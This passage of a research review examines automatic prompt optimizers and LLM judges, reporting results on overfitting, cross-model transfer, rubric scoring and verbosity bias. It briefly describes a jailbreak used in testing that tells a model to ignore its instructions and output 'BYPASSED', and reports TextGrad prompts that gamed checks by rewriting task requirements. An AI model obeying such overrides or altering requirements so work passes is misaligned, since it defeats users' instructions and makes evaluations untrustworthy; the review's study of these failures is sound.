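where L(p) is the length of the prompt in tokens and s̄(p), between 0 and 1, is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A prompt of 100 tokens whose rules apply to 90% of inputs scores 10. One of 400 tokens whose rules apply to 25% scores 300. The formula expresses an aim and is not something the method calculates, because nobody can measure exactly how widely a rule applies.

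TextReg, Fu and colleagues' optimizer based on TextGrad, sorts each criticism of the prompt into general rules, fixes for single cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. If the last edit made the prompt much longer or narrower, TextReg adds an instruction to make it shorter or more general.

To test for overfitting, they optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects. They also optimized prompts on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of arithmetic problems. The table shows accuracy for one of the four target models, Phi-3.5-Mini, averaged over four searches for each optimizer.

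| Test | Fixed step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 57.0% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 50.5% | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Tracking swaps, 5 objects | 89.6% | 83.6% | 94.1% |
| Tracking swaps, 7 objects | 89.1% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 90.4% | 80.6% | 88.5% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.0% | 86.8% | 94.7% |

Across all four target models and six tests, TextGrad's prompts scored below the fixed prompt in 14 of 24 cases, and TextReg's did so in only two. Narrow rules are a plausible reason for the difference, but they are probably not the only cause of TextGrad's losses. The optimizers wrote their prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the four target models, so TextGrad's prompts were tested on new models as well as new questions.

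### Too few training examples?

A small training set should make overfitting worse, since a few unusual questions can dominate the criticism. Singh's main experiment appears to be an extreme case, with GPT-4o-mini solving hard arithmetic problems and the optimizers using 30 training questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy on 50 test questions |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning | 70.0% |
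| Fixed general step-by-step prompt | 68.0% |
| Baseline prompt | 62.4% |
| MAGE | 46.4% |
| GEPA | 34.0% |

Both fixed prompts beat both optimizers at no cost. GEPA lost 28 points, which Singh attributes to overfitting on the small training set.

The training scores make overfitting a doubtful explanation. An overfitted prompt should do well on the questions it was fitted to, but in the one GEPA run with published training scores, accuracy on those questions rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%. The baseline prompt scored about 33% in training and 62.4% in testing, a gap far too large to be chance. Either the training questions were much harder or Singh measured the two scores differently. Singh also acknowledges that some published training scores are 41.7%, which is impossible with 30 questions.

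GEPA also had 30 training questions on a set of logic puzzles, where it scored 79.2%, the same as the baseline prompt. Thirty examples were evidently too few to help, but they did no harm. Singh's advice to try a good fixed prompt before running a search is sound whatever caused the loss on arithmetic.

### The same prompt on another model

In the chess experiments by Lesort and colleagues, results depended heavily on the target model. All eight models attempted the same 559 test puzzles, and the table shows average accuracy over three runs for four of them. *BootstrapFewShot* keeps the instruction unchanged and adds examples that the model solved correctly in training.

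| Target model | Baseline | BootstrapFewShot | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 14.6% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 11.1% | 12.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 23.2% | 31.5% | Prompt unchanged |

On the same task, BootstrapFewShot raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.5. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Lesort and colleagues did not correct for testing many combinations, but 14 of the 43 combinations in which the prompt changed were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce only about two.

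Part of the largest gain may come from formatting. With the baseline prompt, 4.9% of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's answers were illegal moves, even though the input listed every legal move. Lesort and colleagues note that an answer in the wrong format can also count as illegal.

They then gave each model prompts optimized for the others. Of 49 combinations, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy for five of the seven other models. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy to 17.6%, higher than any optimizer achieved when run on DeepSeek itself. A prompt can therefore contain generally useful advice, but a large gain on one model doesn't indicate that the prompt will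 help others.

The improvement on puzzles did not clearly carry over to games either. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves from standard openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program. Stockfish measured no significant improvement in the average quality of their moves.

### General advice can damage a specific task

Some additions to prompts seem too general to overfit. Commey added the same generic rules to prompts for three tasks and ran 30 cases of each task with two small models. In one task, the model had to answer from a supplied text and cite it. A case passed only if the response met every requirement.

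| Task | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details as JSON | 0 → 2 | 4 → 22 |
| Answering with citations | 19 → 22 | 26 → 9 |
| Following format instructions | 20 → 20 | 20 → 17 |

The rules that helped Qwen with extraction made it fail most of the citation cases. Its confidence intervals for citations, 70% to 95% before and 17% to 48% after, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same rules slightly helped Llama with citations. Gong and Wen also found that the associations between kinds of edit and accuracy differed by task, but Commey changed the prompts directly, so the rules themselves probably caused the changes in Commey's results.

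A conflict between the rules and the task could explain the loss, so Commey also tried general guidance that told the model to keep to the required format and sources. This hurt Qwen less, and it passed 21 citation cases, but Llama's passes fell from 19 to 16. Even advice that doesn't contradict the task can apparently make a small model more likely to miss a specific requirement.

The failed citation cases may have included correct answers, because the scoring program required a citation mark as well as expected words. Commey also wrote the prompts, tests and scoring rules, and ran each case only once. The results show that a generic improvement can do damage, but not how often.

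### When do the methods work?

Defenders of prompt optimization can attribute many of these failures to small validation sets, uninformative feedback or tasks the model can already do. There is evidence for all three explanations, though it is weakest for small validation sets.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, increasing the validation set from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. MIPROv2's gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. But more validation questions did not significantly help on GSM8K, where no version of the search gained more than 3.1 points, or help GEPA on any task. Validation uses up the search budget, so with a limit of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA found only three prompts when it had to check each one on 256 questions. More than doubling the budget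 did not change the result.

The chess study offers some evidence that written feedback helps. GEPA and SIMBA were the only optimizers that used it as well as scores, and one or the other had the highest average for seven of the eight models. But the optimizers had different budgets, so feedback may not be the only reason. In Singh's experiment, OPRO, which sees only scores, returned the baseline prompt every time. With GPT-4.1-mini, GEPA beat Chen's generate-and-select search by 6 points on HotpotQA, though the two tied on average.

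The evidence that rewriting helps on harder tasks is stronger. Besides the gains on competition mathematics, Chen reports that GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 40.3% to 63.3% on HotpotQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on HoVer, which tests checking claims against several documents. In both tests the system had to search for evidence, so the rewriter had several steps to improve.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* found no gain from GEPA on an easier version of HotpotQA, in which the models were given the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had an F1 score of 81.5% with a one-line prompt and 80.9% with GEPA's. For Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA kept the original prompt. A careful prompt written by a person scored more than 2 points below the one-line prompt for both models, which also suggests that there was little room for improvement.

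On MATH-500, GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% on 250 test problems. It corrected 22 answers and made three correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 87.1% on the 139 hardest problems but stayed at 93.8% on the 65 easiest.

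## How do judges score a prompt, and do their scores predict accuracy?

A judge can read a prompt or the answers it produces, and can score them one at a time or compare two side by side.

| What the judge reads | What the shop might ask | Runs of the target model |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | How clear is this instruction, from 1 to 5? | None |
| Two prompts | Which instruction is better? | None |
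| One answer | Is this label right? | One per review |
| Two answers to the same review | Which answer is better? | Two per review |

A judge that has the correct label can score an answer by comparing it with the label. Without the label, the judge has to work out the right answer itself, and it may be no better at that than the target model.

Rating a prompt's text takes few model calls and no labelled examples. The shop made 400 calls to the target model to test four prompts, but a judge could rate their text in four calls. People who lack labelled examples could use a judge's help. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people revised prompts for labelling data with no correct labels to check against, and only nine had improved accuracy after four or more rounds.

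### What counts as a well-written prompt?

*What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers and blog posts and identifies 21 properties for rating a prompt's text, including clarity, politeness, stated objectives, worked examples and logical structure. The survey found no paper that showed a benefit from two of the properties, respect for societal norms and a balance between factual accuracy and creativity.

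Do and colleagues also used reasoning tasks to compare prompts with one improved property against prompts with several. Improving one property often helped more than improving several, but a rubric that averages its criteria would give the prompt with several improvements the higher score.

Good writing may not affect the target model's accuracy much either. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) varied the grammar and vocabulary of prompts without changing their meaning. Accuracy did not generally depend on how common the words were, how ambiguous the prompt was, or how closely it resembled ordinary text. The models they tested are old, but Gong and Wen's more recent study also found few links between GPT-4o's ratings of prompts and changes in accuracy.

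### Testing a judge against accuracy

The usual measure of whether scores predict accuracy is a *rank correlation*. It is 1 if the scores put the prompts in the same order as accuracy does, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Spearman's version, for n prompts without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks. Suppose a judge rates the four prompts from the shop's validation round. The scores are invented.

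| Prompt | Correct out of 100 reviews | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Negative" if the review mentions any fault | 74 | 4.5 |
| "Positive" if the writer is satisfied without serious reservations | 86 | 4.0 |
| Overall tone of the review | 79 | 3.5 |
| Baseline | 80 | 2.5 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The judge scores the rule about faults highest because it is the most explicit. The rule's wording doesn't show that the staff label reviews differently.

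### PEEM

*PEEM* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for both prompts and answers. A judge, GPT-4o-mini by default, scores them on nine criteria, each from 1 to 5, and gives a written reason for each score.

- The prompt criteria are clarity and structure, linguistic quality, and fairness.
- The answer criteria are accuracy, coherence, relevance, objectivity, clarity, and conciseness.

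Scoring a prompt together with its answer cost about $0.002. Hong and colleagues tested five target models on seven benchmarks. Across these 35 combinations, the judge's average score for answer accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97 with actual accuracy. This score rated the answers rather than the prompts, and the judge's instructions included the correct answer, so the correlation shows that a judge with an answer key can rank results well.

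The judge was lenient even when it had the answer key. Gemma 2 9B answered 34.9% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly, but the judge gave its answers an average accuracy score of 3.78. Even if every correct answer received a 5, the wrong ones averaged about 3.1. Some of those answers may have been correct but in a form that the accuracy program did not recognize.

Hong and colleagues do not report a correlation between scores on the prompt criteria and accuracy, but their published averages imply one of about 0.95. The results for a single benchmark, GSM8K, suggest that this high correlation is not strong evidence that a good prompt score predicts accuracy.

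| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.1% | 83.6% | 86.0% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Average prompt score | 4.13 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 4.71 | 4.70 |

All five models apparently received the same prompts, so a score based only on a prompt's text should be the same for every model. PEEM's judge reads the prompt together with the answer, and a good answer probably raised the prompt's score. A score that depends on the answer can't replace running the target model, because the model has to produce that answer first.

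### Changes that damage a prompt

Hong and colleagues also altered prompts in four ways to see whether the scores would fall. They added misleading hints, introduced contradictions, removed information, or used a jailbreak to tell the model to ignore its instructions and output only "BYPASSED". The table shows the average change in score on the five reasoning benchmarks.

| Alteration | Prompt score | Answer score |
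|---|---|---|
| Misleading hint | −0.53 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Missing information | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| Jailbreak | −0.38 | −2.68 |

The jailbreak damaged the answers by far the most but lowered the prompt score least. The other three changes hardly affected the answer score. The answer score is questionable here too, because it averages all six criteria. In the published example of missing information, the numbers in an arithmetic problem are blank, so the target model could only guess the solution.

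On the two classification benchmarks, every alteration, including the jailbreak, raised the prompt score by 2.7 to 3.5 points. The original prompts contained only the text to classify, and the alterations added instructions of some kind. The paper's overall averages do not match these detailed figures, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

The result also depends on the judge. Averaged over all benchmarks, contradictions lowered the prompt score by 0.73 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by only 0.05 with Gemma 2 9B. Three graduate students rated a sample of 210 answers, and their ratings agreed well with PEEM's, but they did not rate prompts.

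### PEEM's rewriting loop

PEEM can also guide a rewriter:

1. The target model answers with the current prompt.
2. The judge scores the answer on the six answer criteria and gives its reasons.
3. The rewriter writes one new prompt from the scores alone and another from the scores and reasons.
4. The second prompt starts the next round, for up to four rounds.

The feedback contains no prompt scores. It depends on labels because the judge has the correct answers, although Hong and colleagues say the method needs no human annotation. They compare their results with published figures for PRewrite, the reinforcement-learning method.

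| Prompt | AG News (four topics) | SST-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, baseline | 59.0% | 73.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rewritten from scores | 70.4% | 87.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rewritten from scores and reasons | 83.9% | 92.2% | 65.3% |
| PRewrite, baseline | 76.9% | 96.3% | 29.9% |
| PRewrite, best version | 85.2% | 96.6% | 53.6% |

PEEM's reported gain of "up to 11.7 points" is the difference on GSM8K between its own rewriting loop, at 65.3%, and PRewrite, at 53.6%. This compares different models as well as different methods, because PEEM's loop used Gemma and PRewrite's figures come from an earlier study with Google's PaLM 2-S. Gemma scored 57.1% before any rewriting, already above PRewrite's final score. Over their own baselines, PEEM's loop gained 8.2 points and PRewrite gained 23.7.

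The loop's gains over its own baselines are large, especially with written reasons. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they tested the prompts on questions not used for feedback, so the gains may be overstated.

In a related experiment, four rewrites raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.1% to 65.3% and the prompt score from 4.12 to 4.70, and both rose at every step. Any two quantities that increase from round to round would show the same pattern. A better test of whether scores predict accuracy would be to check whether the judge scores the most accurate of several prompts from the same round highest.

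### TAPR's reward for a well-written prompt

Savolainen and colleagues made a judge's rating of the text part of the reward for training a rewriter. For a rewritten prompt p and the target model's answer y, the reward is

R = αT(y, y*) + βQ(p),

where y* is the correct answer, T scores the answer against it, and Q is the judge's score for the prompt's meaning and wording, from 0 to 5. The two parts have equal weight. During training, Savolainen and colleagues averaged the ratings of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The second was also the target model.

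They trained the rewriters with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which here compares the rewards of four versions of each prompt. The table shows Phi-4-mini's prompts before and after training, with the resulting accuracy.

| Task and prompt | Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, baseline | "SOLUTION" | 82.4% |
| GSM8K, untrained rewriter | "write a function in Python that returns the sum of all even numbers" | 11.9% |
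| GSM8K, trained rewriter | "Provide a step-by-step solution to the problem", with "justifications for each step" | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions, baseline | "Answer the question" | 56.3% |
| Natural Questions, untrained rewriter | "Provide a detailed explanation of the process you used to answer the question" | 48.8% |
| Natural Questions, trained rewriter | "Answer the question and provide a brief explanation for your answer." | 59.2% |

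The untrained rewriter made up a programming exercise and put it in front of every arithmetic problem. Training raised accuracy by nearly 72 points, but almost all of that gain recovered accuracy lost to the first rewrite. The gain over the one-word baseline prompt was 1.2 points.

The Python prompt clearly sets the wrong task, so a judge could reject it by reading it, without running the target model. Choosing among prompts that all set the right task is harder.

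The full results also cover HotpotQA and a second rewriter, Llama 3.2 3B. In the rows marked "picks from five", the trained rewriter wrote five prompts and chose one itself.

| Rewriter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | 56.3% | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, untrained | 48.8% | 53.2% | 11.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained | 59.2% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained, picks from five | 57.3% | 53.2% | 83.6% |
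| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 58.3% | 53.2% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 62.2% | 56.0% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained, picks from five | 59.1% | 55.0% | 81.8% |

The standard error of a difference is about 2.2 points on the two question-answering tasks and 1.7 on GSM8K. The only trained rewriter to beat the baseline by more than twice the standard error was Llama 3.2 3B, which gained 5.9 points on Natural Questions. The prompt it wrote specified "a well-supported answer" in 50 to 75 words or a few bullet points, with evidence or examples. Savolainen and colleagues trained each rewriter only once per task, so another run might have produced a different prompt and a different gain.

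Other ways of training did worse. With PPO, the algorithm that PRewrite uses, accuracy stayed below the baseline in all three settings tested. Phi-4-mini was also trained to imitate examples of good prompt writing, some of them with human ratings, but its prompts scored 54.0% on Natural Questions and 71.0% on GSM8K, both below the baseline.

### Did the prompt rating help?

To find out what the judge's rating of the text contributed, Savolainen and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini again without it.

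| Reward | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score and prompt score | 59.2% | 83.6% |
| Answer score only | 57.2% | 82.8% |

The differences, 2.0 and 0.8 points, are smaller than their standard errors. Savolainen and colleagues conclude that the rating improves accuracy, but a single run of each version can't establish this.

The rating changed the rewriter's wording. Without it, the rewriter returned "Answer the question." and "Provide the solution.", which hardly differ from the baseline prompts. The first still scored 0.9 points higher than the baseline prompt, so differences of about a point mean little in these experiments.

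Answer scores alone also stopped the rewriter from producing the Python prompt, so the rating was not needed for that either. The rating's clearest effect was to make the prompts longer and more detailed. Savolainen and colleagues do not publish the judge's scores for individual prompts, so readers can't check whether the higher-rated prompts were more accurate.

### Letting the rewriter choose

Savolainen and colleagues hoped that a rewriter trained in this way would also learn to recognize a good prompt. In the main experiments, letting the rewriter pick from five candidate prompts lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth.

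The rewriter may still have chosen well, because the five candidates may have been worse on average than the single prompt. It wrote the single prompt at temperature 0 and the candidates at temperature 0.5, which makes the candidates more varied. Testing all five on the same questions would show whether the rewriter chose better than chance.

Selection did better in additional experiments. It raised accuracy in all five comparisons that used a different rewriter (Qwen3-4B) or different target models. With GPT-4o-mini as the target model, for example, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 86.4% to 88.4%. In six further comparisons, the rewriter changed each question as well as the instructions and chose from three candidates. Selection raised accuracy in three of these and lowered it in the other three. Over all 17 comparisons, it raised accuracy in eight, lowered it in eight and made no difference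 in one.

### When ratings and results disagree

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) evaluated both the text of prompts and how well they worked. The study used 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each prompt is a complete task with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. TextGrad and two versions of the paper's own optimizer, also called PrefPO, rewrote every prompt. GPT-4.1 rated the text for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance, giving up to two points for each.

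| Prompts | Rating of the text (0 to 6) | GPT-4o's responses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.50 | 39.9% |
| PrefPO, with minimal changes | 5.26 | 88.7% |
| PrefPO | 5.16 | 91.5% |
| TextGrad | 2.76 | 92.7% |

The ranking by rating is exactly the reverse of the ranking by results. The three optimizers' pass rates are too close to rank reliably, but all are far above the original prompts' rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the originals, because Singhal and colleagues chose them for their failures and the rewrites for their high pass rates.

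The low rating for TextGrad may still be deserved. Some of its prompts passed more often because they changed the task. One, for example, replaced "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65". GPT-4.1 flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this kind of gaming, compared with 37% of PrefPO's and 13% of the originals. Such prompts are harder to maintain and impose limits the user never asked for. The rating reflects these faults but does not predict the pass rate.

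Sixteen of the company's researchers and engineers rated some of the same prompts. They also preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's α = 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent across its own repeated ratings, but that doesn't show its ratings were right.

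### Judging what the prompts produce

In PrefPO's search, the judge compares two sets of answers without seeing the prompts, which Singhal and colleagues withheld so that persuasive instructions could not influence the choice. The rewriter then revises the losing prompt using the judge's written feedback.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* describes another search of this kind, called PDO. The judge compares answers from two prompts to the same question, and PDO chooses the prompt with the highest *Copeland score*, which is the number of other prompts it beats in more than half of their comparisons. Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, so PDO concentrates on the pairs whose results would be most informative.

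No labels are needed, but when two answers differ, the judge has to identify the correct one. The table shows how often it did so; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Identifying geometric shapes | Tracking seven objects | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 98% | 99% |

The judge's errors affected which prompt won. Out of 20 prompts, the one Llama scored highest was about the second or third most accurate on the two easier tasks, but only sixth to eighth on geometric shapes. A stronger judge reduces the problem. The shop could pay for one during the search, then use a cheaper model to label its reviews.

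PrefPO can run with or without labels, which give the correct answers. Labels made little difference on six of nine tasks. But on a task that involves identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy was 81.8% with labels and 67.7% without. Giving the judge more unlabelled examples did not help, probably because it could not identify the better answers.

A judge can have this weakness even when its overall accuracy is high. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt classified 96.6% of answers correctly overall, but only 61.8% in ambiguous cases. Adding examples to the judge's prompt raised accuracy in ambiguous cases to at most 66.3%. Two good prompts will usually produce the same answers to easy questions, so the judge's choice between them depends mostly on the hard ones.

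Some tasks, such as describing a person's taste in music, have no single correct answer. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify generates written profiles of its listeners' tastes. The researchers had judges rate profiles produced by seven versions of the prompt. The version that scored highest for factuality and coherence was not the best for specificity, so the choice depended on which criterion mattered most. The researchers also tested whether the profiles helped predict what people would listen to next, which does not rely on a judge's opinion.

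Comparing answers side by side often works better than scoring them separately. In PDO's tests on open-ended questions, side-by-side comparison led to a better prompt than scoring from 1 to 5 in seven of eight cases. But the two methods can give opposite results. GPT-4o-mini scored news summaries from Llama 3.2 3B's trained prompt lower on average (3.44 out of 5) than those from its untrained prompt (3.79). When Savolainen and colleagues showed it both summaries together, it chose the one from the trained prompt 67% of the time.

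The order of the summaries had an even larger effect. GPT-4o-mini preferred the summary from the trained prompt in 94% of cases when it came second and in 39% when it came first. Savolainen and colleagues therefore randomized the order.

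## Do scoring rubrics favour longer prompts?

A rubric for prompts is often a list of things that a prompt should contain, such as an output format or a rule for unclear cases. If each item counts only whether something is present, adding text can raise the score but cannot lower it. A rubric with k items gives a prompt p the score

S(p) = c₁(p) + c₂(p) + … + cₖ(p),

where cᵢ(p) is 1 if item i is present and 0 if it is missing. Everything present in p is still there after a rewriter appends more text t, so S(p + t) ≥ S(p).

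This advantage for longer prompts exists even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly. *Verbosity bias* is a separate problem, in which a judge tends to score longer text higher even when the extra length adds nothing useful. For example, a biased judge might give a prompt extra credit for stating the output format three times, though the rubric above gives no credit for repetition.

### A five-item rubric for the shop

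Suppose the shop's judge gives one point for each of five items. The rubric is invented.

| Item | One-line prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | Yes | Yes |
| Names the permitted labels | Yes | Yes |
| Specifies an output format | No | Yes |
| Explains how to decide unclear cases | No | Yes |
| Asks for a reason | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **2** | **5** |

The longer prompt scores much higher, but nobody has run either prompt on any reviews, so the scores don't measure accuracy. The longer prompt gets one point for defining "positive" by whether the writer would recommend the product. That definition conflicts with the staff's star ratings, but the rubric item only requires the prompt to have a rule.

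The same rubric gives three points to two of the prompts from the shop's validation round. One labels a review negative if it mentions any fault, and it labelled 74 of 100 reviews correctly. The other labels a review positive if the writer is satisfied without serious reservations, and it labelled 86 correctly. The baseline prompt gets two points and labelled 80 correctly. The rubric therefore ranks the least accurate prompt above the baseline and level with the most accurate.

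Most real rubrics leave more to the judge's discretion. The judges in PEEM and TAPR, for example, rate general qualities such as clarity, so they could mark down a rambling prompt. Whether they do depends partly on how they react to length.

### How strongly do judges favour longer answers?

Most research on verbosity bias is about how models judge answers rather than prompts. An early study, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), found that model judges agreed with people less often when people preferred the shorter answer.

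Longer answers are often more complete, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate length from content. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions and an expanded version of each that was meant to add no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is

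b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer),

which is 0 if the judge has no overall preference and 1 if it always chooses the longer answer. Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, to check that judges notice when content is missing.

| Judge | Bias, simple prompt | Bias, with written reasoning | Bias, with reasoning and rubric | Chose the complete answer over the cut one (simple prompt) |
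|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, three judges preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter ones. With 50 pairs, the standard error of b can be as high as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no preference. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 is less than two standard errors of that size from zero. The pairs were also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the answer counted as longer was the base answer, not the padded one.

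The rubric had judges score answers on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. When judges used it, wrote out their reasoning and saw each pair in both orders, they favoured length more than with the simple prompt in four cases out of five. A long answer can easily look complete and deeply reasoned. However, written reasoning alone produced most of the increase in GPT-4o's preference for length, and the published figures do not isolate the effect of the rubric.

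Padding can also make judges choose a wrong answer. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. They had GPT-4o make the rejected answer about 50% longer by adding redundant phrasing and restating points. They released the individual verdicts for this experiment but no summary results.

They did publish results for a harsher test on their own set of 2,092 questions. GPT-4o added an error to one of two answers, then expanded the faulty answer to about twice its length. For comparison, it also reworded the answers in a more formal style at roughly the same length. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer both before and after the change.

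| Judge | Right before and after rewording | Right before and after padding | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 10.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 0.8 |

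Llama 3.3 70B must have been right on at least 95.0% of the unchanged pairs, but it was right both before and after padding on only 64.0%. Padding therefore turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 31% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected, so not all judges have this weakness.

The result also depends on the test. GPT-4o had no clear preference for length with Soumik's simple prompt, but padding reversed more than a quarter of its verdicts in this test. This may be because the judge had to find an error, and extra text can make an error harder to notice. The judging prompt also asked which answer was more "complete", which may have favoured the longer one.

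*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares the preferences of language-model judges with those of human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini is also the default judge in PEEM and one of the two judges that rated prompts in TAPR's training.

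Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias in the 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs rated by experts. The correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge. They limit this conclusion to the one set of judging instructions they used.

Their measure may also be too crude to detect the bias. The answers differed in quality as well as length, so a preference for length that mattered only in close cases could barely affect the overall correlation. Since longer answers are often more complete, even an unbiased judge might show a correlation above 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B, which showed some of the strongest length bias in the other three recent studies, had a correlation of only 0.001 by this measure. The padded pairs are better evidence of whether judges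 reward useless length, although the judges tested on them were released in 2025 or earlier.

### Do these findings apply to prompts?

These experiments all tested judges of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about judges of prompts. Extra detail is more likely to be useful in a prompt than in an answer that is already complete, because the target model may need it. The experiments also had judges choose between two answers, while a rubric usually scores one prompt at a time. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* points out that research on judge bias has mostly concerned choices between two answers, so less is known about bias in single scores.

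A judge that favours a long rewrite may be responding to its layout, since rewriters often add headings, lists and tags. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. For the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, these scores were well above their scores for length. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

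The ratings in *PrefPO*, by Singhal and colleagues, address the question more directly because the judge, GPT-4.1, read prompts. The rubric measures "prompt hygiene". A prompt loses points if it repeats requirements, contains many "do not" clauses or tells the model to check its own work. This helps explain why the short original prompts scored highest and TextGrad's much longer rewrites scored lowest. TextGrad did worst on quality of specification, scoring 0.63 out of 2.

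A rubric can therefore favour shorter prompts. But these ratings do not show that GPT-4.1 is free of verbosity bias, because the long prompts differed from the short ones in content as well as length. The judge's instructions also included eight example prompts with scores, and only the shortest received all six points.

### Optimizers also write long prompts

A rewriter may produce long prompts for reasons other than a biased judge. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, no judge rated the wording of the prompts during the search. PrefPO's judge received only the task's criteria and the outputs of two prompts drawn from a pool. The rewriter then improved the losing prompt, and the new version joined the pool. The search ran for 15 rounds.

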